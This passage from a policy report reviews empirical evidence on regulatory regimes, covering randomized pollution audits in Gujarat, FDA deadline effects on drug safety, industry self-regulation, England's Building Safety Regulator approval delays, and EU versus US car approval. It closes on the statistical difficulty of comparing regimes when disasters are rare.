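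Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the board. The sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A control group of 240 kept the old system. For the other 233, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
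- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated 20 per cent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they looked plausible. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 per cent, to about 6 per cent of audits. About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system polluted less than the control group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest factories improved most, probably because the board kept its harshest penalties for them.

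Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year. These firms reported more truthfully under the new system, so the old results were not due simply to a few dishonest auditors. Boeing also pays its designees, so replacing them with more honest people might help less than changing who selects them and who checks their work.

However, the trial can't show how much the source of the money mattered, because the researchers changed all four things together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. Without repeat readings, an auditor paid by a central fund could still take a bribe. Even with those checks, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency if factories hired them. About 30 per cent of the factories in each group also submitted no audit in a typical year. Pollution is also unusually easy to check, since a second team can measure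 it again ten days later, whereas nobody can check an assumption about how pilots will react that way.

In a companion experiment in Gujarat, published in 2018, the researchers tested whether more inspection would help by doubling the rate of government inspections at some factories. They chose the extra visits at random, and compliance rose only slightly. Inspectors who used their own judgement had been better at finding the worst polluters, so the extra visits went largely to factories that needed them less. A regulator that takes back work from company employees could waste its engineers' time in the same way if it spreads that time evenly over easy and difficult findings.

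### Deadlines and drug safety

Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hire reviewers. In return, the FDA promises to meet deadlines. By 2008 it aimed to decide on 90 per cent of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs. Average review times had fallen from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

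Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) asked whether the deadlines had made approvals less safe. Carpenter is the political scientist who later examined drug-style approval for AI with Ezell. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) explains that they used the approval times of new drugs reviewed between 1950 and 2004 to see how the deadlines had changed the pattern. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times. MM+M, a medical marketing magazine, gives the main result for approvals since 1993:

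- approved just before the deadline: 97 drugs, of which 14 per cent, or about 14 drugs, later had serious safety problems
- approved at other times: 216 drugs, of which 3 per cent, or about six, had such problems

At the lower rate, about three of the 97 drugs would have had problems, so the difference is 11 drugs. A difference this small is sensitive to errors. If the records had wrongly placed four of the problem drugs in the first group, the corrected rates would be 11 and 5 per cent, and the ratio would fall from nearly five to a little over two.

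The FDA objected immediately, as Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported, and its officials challenged the data in a letter to the journal that had published the study. The drugs' difficulty could also explain the result, because reviewers may take longest over difficult drugs, and these could be more dangerous with or without a deadline. If difficulty were the only cause, drugs approved after the deadline should also be risky, and those were in the safer comparison group. But that group also included easy drugs approved early, so its better safety record doesn't rule out difficulty as the cause.

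Later studies make the association more credible. Carpenter and other colleagues found it again in 2012 using a broader set of safety measures. In 2017, a separate team led by Nicholas Downing examined 222 drugs and biological treatments approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved within 60 days of a deadline had later safety events, ranging from new warnings to withdrawal, at about 1.9 times the rate of the others. The effect was much smaller than in the first study, and neither team could assign drugs to deadlines at random.

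None of this shows that the deadlines did more harm than good. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs under the fee system had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even on extreme assumptions, they put the loss from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe at no more than about 56,000 years. More staff and less rigid deadlines might let the FDA work quickly without the extra risk, according to the first deadline study. The same changes would also be a sensible way to soften the NRC's new 18-month limit, particularly when a reviewer still has a serious question near the end.

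### Promises without penalties

In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of codes on safety, health and pollution that its members had to adopt. For years the programme had no outside inspectors and no real penalties.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members of the chemical industry's self-regulation programme with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that their plants reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. The whole industry was getting cleaner, so a study of members alone would have made the programme look effective. But members improved no faster than non-members, and possibly more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because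 companies could benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expensive work to others.

Companies chose whether to join, so the two groups may have differed in ways the emissions figures don't measure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in a 2013 study of 3,278 plants by comparing members' plants with statistically similar plants owned by non-members. They found that membership increased toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent.

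In a second paper that year, however, they found that membership cut accidents by roughly two-thirds. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and stops production, while much of the harm from pollution falls on people living nearby. The Robens committee thought employers and workers had a shared interest in preventing accidents, and these results suggest it was partly right. The results give less support to self-regulation where most of the harm would fall on outsiders.

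By 2002, when the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the trade association's reply to Lenox, the industry had replaced the programme's old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. They also need clear and impartial checks on compliance.

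Public regulators sometimes invite companies to police themselves. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them and correct them. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which ones kept commitments to regulate themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor compliance record.

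The last result is a problem for regulators because the companies that most need to improve are the least likely to keep their word. strategy+business' *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies* describes a similar finding from an earlier paper by the same researchers, in which self-policing worked for firms with good records but not for those with a history of violations. Companies with poor records may have had harder problems to fix, so the records don't prove bad faith, but a regulator can still use them to decide where to inspect. At Goliat, the Norwegian regulator knew about repeated breaches when it accepted Eni's promise to finish the work.

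Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement. Their study compared stronger and weaker oversight within one American legal system, so it is less clear how much surveillance a company needs before its promises become reliable. AI developers, for example, face much less inspection than any plant in the sample.

### Laws that make companies write a plan

Some laws require a company to study its own risks but don't prescribe how to reduce them or what result to achieve. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, calls this management-based regulation. In the 1990s, 14 American states passed laws of this kind that made factories examine their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it. Most of these laws didn't require the factory to carry out its plan.

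She compared factories in those states with factories elsewhere, using a sample of more than 31,000. Factories that had to write plans reduced their toxic releases by about 30 per cent more than the others and were more likely to change their processes to create less waste. People who have to write down how their plant works sometimes find a problem worth fixing, as with the British oil platform's missing shutdown valves.

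The effect faded after about six years, perhaps because companies had by then made the cheap improvements, or because later plans became routine paperwork. States that passed such laws may also have been stricter in other ways. Another weakness is that factories reported their own releases and did not have to report chemicals they used in small enough quantities. In a 2008 study of Massachusetts, Bennear estimated that up to 40 per cent of the state's reported decline could have come from factories that dropped below this reporting threshold. These factories had used less of the chemical, but some of their releases continued unreported.

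Her result supports the safety case's basic method, but it doesn't show whether a regulator needs to accept the plan. A trial could answer this by requiring all companies to write plans but only half to get a regulator's acceptance. Nobody appears to have run such a trial for a serious hazard.

### What approval costs at England's Building Safety Regulator

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread over the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. At the time, either a council or a private firm normally checked building work in England. A 1984 law let the builder choose which, so they competed for customers. The public inquiry into the fire found that this competition gave inspectors a reason to please the companies they were meant to check.

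Besides the conflict of interest created by competition, there was a second one at Grenfell, where the council that checked the work also owned the tower. The Building Control Independent Panel (2026), which the government set up after the inquiry, pointed to this second conflict. It also heard that some private firms charge too little and then inspect too little, like the low-priced auditors in Gujarat. The panel wrote that if it were designing a system afresh, it "would not create one that allows dutyholders to choose their own regulator". For now, it would let builders of most buildings continue to express a preference.

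Different rules have applied to tall buildings since 2023. A new public body, the Building Safety Regulator, must approve work on residential buildings, hospitals and care homes that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. The regulator's *Building control approval for higher-risk buildings* lists what it checks at gateway 2, the stage before work starts: whether the design meets the building regulations, whether the client will manage the project properly and whether the people appointed are competent. Starting without approval is a crime. The client remains legally responsible for the application, so approval doesn't transfer all responsibility to the regulator. The completed building needs another approval, at gateway 3.

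The regulator has 12 weeks to decide on a new building and eight weeks for work on an existing one, unless the applicant agrees to an extension. It has rarely managed this. In August 2025 the median approval time for new buildings was 43 weeks, and it approved only 39 per cent of the applications it decided. A year later these figures were 22 weeks and 92 per cent, as Housing Today (2026) reports. The latest figures, for the 12 weeks to 1 November, come from Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026):

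| Type of work | Decisions | Approved | Median weeks | Legal limit in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings and conversions | 42 | 95% | 20 | 12 |
| Cladding and other external repairs | 122 | 93% | 32 | 8 |
| Internal refurbishment | 218 | 91% | 30 | 8 |
| Health service buildings | 21 | 86% | 20 | 8 or 12 |

The approval rates look better than most applicants' experience, because they leave out applications that the regulator found invalid or that the applicant withdrew. FIS (2026), a trade body for companies that fit out building interiors, gives both sets of figures for 11 May to 1 August:

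- decisions: 340, of which 82 per cent, or about 279, were approvals
- invalid or withdrawn: 300
- approvals as a share of all 640 closed applications: about 44 per cent

For refurbishment alone, the share was about 30 per cent. Some applicants would have corrected their papers and tried again, so the share of projects that failed was probably below 70 per cent. But each failed attempt took time and money, and a median approval time that counts only the final application leaves out the time spent on earlier ones.

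These delays can themselves be dangerous. The approved repairs in the latest period covered 9,956 homes. If each project waited the median 32 weeks instead of the legal eight, the extra delay would add up to about 4,600 years of exposure across all the homes. Some buildings have temporary protection such as fire patrols. Weak applications cause part of the delay. Owners can also begin emergency repairs without approval if they tell the regulator by the end of the next working day, but this exception doesn't normally cover a long-planned cladding replacement.

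In December 2025 a House of Lords committee called the delays "unacceptable", although it welcomed the closer scrutiny (Tuahene, 2025, *Delays caused by Building Safety Regulator approvals leave leaseholders unsafe, say Lords*). It recommended taking smaller works out of the process (The Construction Index, 2025, *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords committee*). This is a good idea, since internal refurbishments made up 54 per cent of the latest decisions.

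The benefits are much harder to measure. The approval rate was 67 per cent in the 12 weeks to 29 March, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data March 2026* (2026), and had risen to 92 per cent by November. Builders may have learned to design safer buildings, or just to write better applications. The regulator may also have become less strict. It had a target of approving at least 65 per cent of applications in 2026, according to Construction Management's *Building Safety Regulator reports strong gateway 2 approval numbers* (2026). An approval target is worse than a speed target, which also puts pressure on reviewers, because they can meet it by approving bad designs. By November, no new building approved under the system had reached the final check, so the regulator couldn't yet compare its approvals with finished buildings.

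### Cars in Europe and America

Cars seem to offer a direct comparison, because manufacturers sell similar models under two regimes. In the United States, a manufacturer certifies that its own cars meet federal safety standards. The government tests some of them later and can order a recall. In the European Union, a national authority must approve a type of car before anyone can sell it.

The diesel emissions scandal shows how a simple comparison of European approval with American self-certification can mislead. Volkswagen installed software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls up during it. On the road, some of its cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The company sold about 11 million cars with the software worldwide. American self-certification doesn't cover exhaust emissions, for which a manufacturer needs a certificate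 from the Environmental Protection Agency before sale. Approval therefore failed in both Europe and the United States, because the authorities relied largely on a standard laboratory test that a manufacturer could program its cars to recognise.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars fitted with measuring equipment on ordinary roads. California's regulator repeated the work and pressed Volkswagen for an explanation. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not certify its next year's models without an explanation. The power to refuse approval helped here only because somebody had tested the cars independently. European researchers had also found high emissions on the road several years earlier, and national authorities had done little about it.

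Europe's system also had a conflict of interest, because manufacturers could choose which country's authority to approach and paid the laboratories that tested their cars. Since 2020, EU law has required more checks on cars already on sale and has let the European Commission order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. European car regulation now relies more on inspection after sale, which had been the main American method for safety.

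More recently, Tesla released its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, without needing government approval, first to a few American customers in 2020 and then to all North American buyers in 2022. In February 2023 it recalled about 363,000 cars because the software could break traffic rules, such as by going straight from a turn-only lane. On 10 April 2026, after more than 18 months of testing, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a version that requires constant driver supervision. Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026) reports that this was the first such approval in Europe.

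RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes checks that went well beyond reading Tesla's file, including over 1,000 of RDW's own test runs on tracks and public roads and an independent review of Tesla's statistics. Tesla must now report monthly rather than yearly. But RDW keeps some of the evidence confidential for commercial reasons. Its first explanation called the system safer than other driver-assistance systems, while the later one claimed only that it was "at least as safe".

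Comparing American and European crash rates still wouldn't show which regime works better. RDW's *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands* says that the American and European versions of the software differ and have different functions. Roads, drivers and reporting rules differ too. European regulators could also learn from several years of American use before they decided, so some of the benefit of European caution depended on American customers taking the risk first.

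RDW also reported in June 2026 that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the system "without any relevant incidents". That sounds like a great deal of driving, but fatal crashes are rare. Suppose that ordinary Dutch traffic causes 5 deaths per billion kilometres:

- deaths expected in 24 million kilometres at the ordinary rate: 0.12
- chance of no deaths at that rate: about 89 per cent
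- chance of no deaths if the system were five times as dangerous: about 55 per cent

A clean record over that distance can therefore rule out frequent minor crashes, but not a death rate several times that of ordinary driving. RDW's track tests and Tesla's monthly reports are more useful because they can record less serious failures.

### Why rare disasters make comparison weak

The same problem is far worse for reactors and oil platforms. For the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a committee of American experts examined how governments should regulate industries where accidents are rare but catastrophic. It found that claims about the advantages of different kinds of regulation are "too often anecdotal" and that systematic research is lacking. Environmental Resource Center's *Safety Regulations for High Hazard Industries* (2017) notes in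 a summary that a rule's effect is hard to assess when the failures it should prevent are already rare.

The Regulatory Review explains that the committee sorted rules by whether they address one specific source of risk (micro) or the overall problem (macro), and by whether they prescribe means or ends. A rule that requires a particular valve is micro-means, and a limit on leaks from that valve is micro-ends. A duty to run a safety management system is macro-means, and a general duty to prevent serious accidents is macro-ends. The committee advised regulators to choose among these types according to the hazard, the industry and their own ability to enforce the rules, instead of relying on lists of generic advantages.

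None of these four types determines who accepts the residual risk, so a study that found good results from macro-means rules would not show whether regulator approval contributed to them.

Even a study designed to compare approval with self-acceptance would need an impractical number of disasters. Suppose that one regime has half the disaster rate of another, that each covers 100 plants, and that researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance:

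- disasters needed: about 46 under the worse regime and 23 under the better one
- disaster rate under the worse regime: 1 in 1,000 per plant a year, or one every 10 years across 100 plants
- time needed: about 460 years

If the rate were 1 in 10,000, the study would take 4,600 years. Adding more countries would shorten it, but they would differ in the age of their plants, the skill of their workers and the money available for maintenance. The technology would also change long before the study ended.

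Governments also tend to change regimes just after a disaster. Many years may then pass without another even if the reform was useless, so almost any reform looks successful. Britain's offshore record since Piper Alpha is therefore only weak evidence that its reform worked. A better method would compare places that changed their rules at different times for reasons unrelated to an accident, but few high-hazard industries have provided such a comparison.

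Researchers can count warning signs instead, such as oil and gas leaks offshore or cracked gears in an aircraft. These happen often enough to show a trend, but they are useful only if they share causes with the disaster. The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 killed 15 workers. A panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker later found that BP had taken falling rates of personal injury as a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions at its refineries. Most of those injuries came from everyday hazards such as falls, and preventing them did little to keep flammable liquid inside the equipment.
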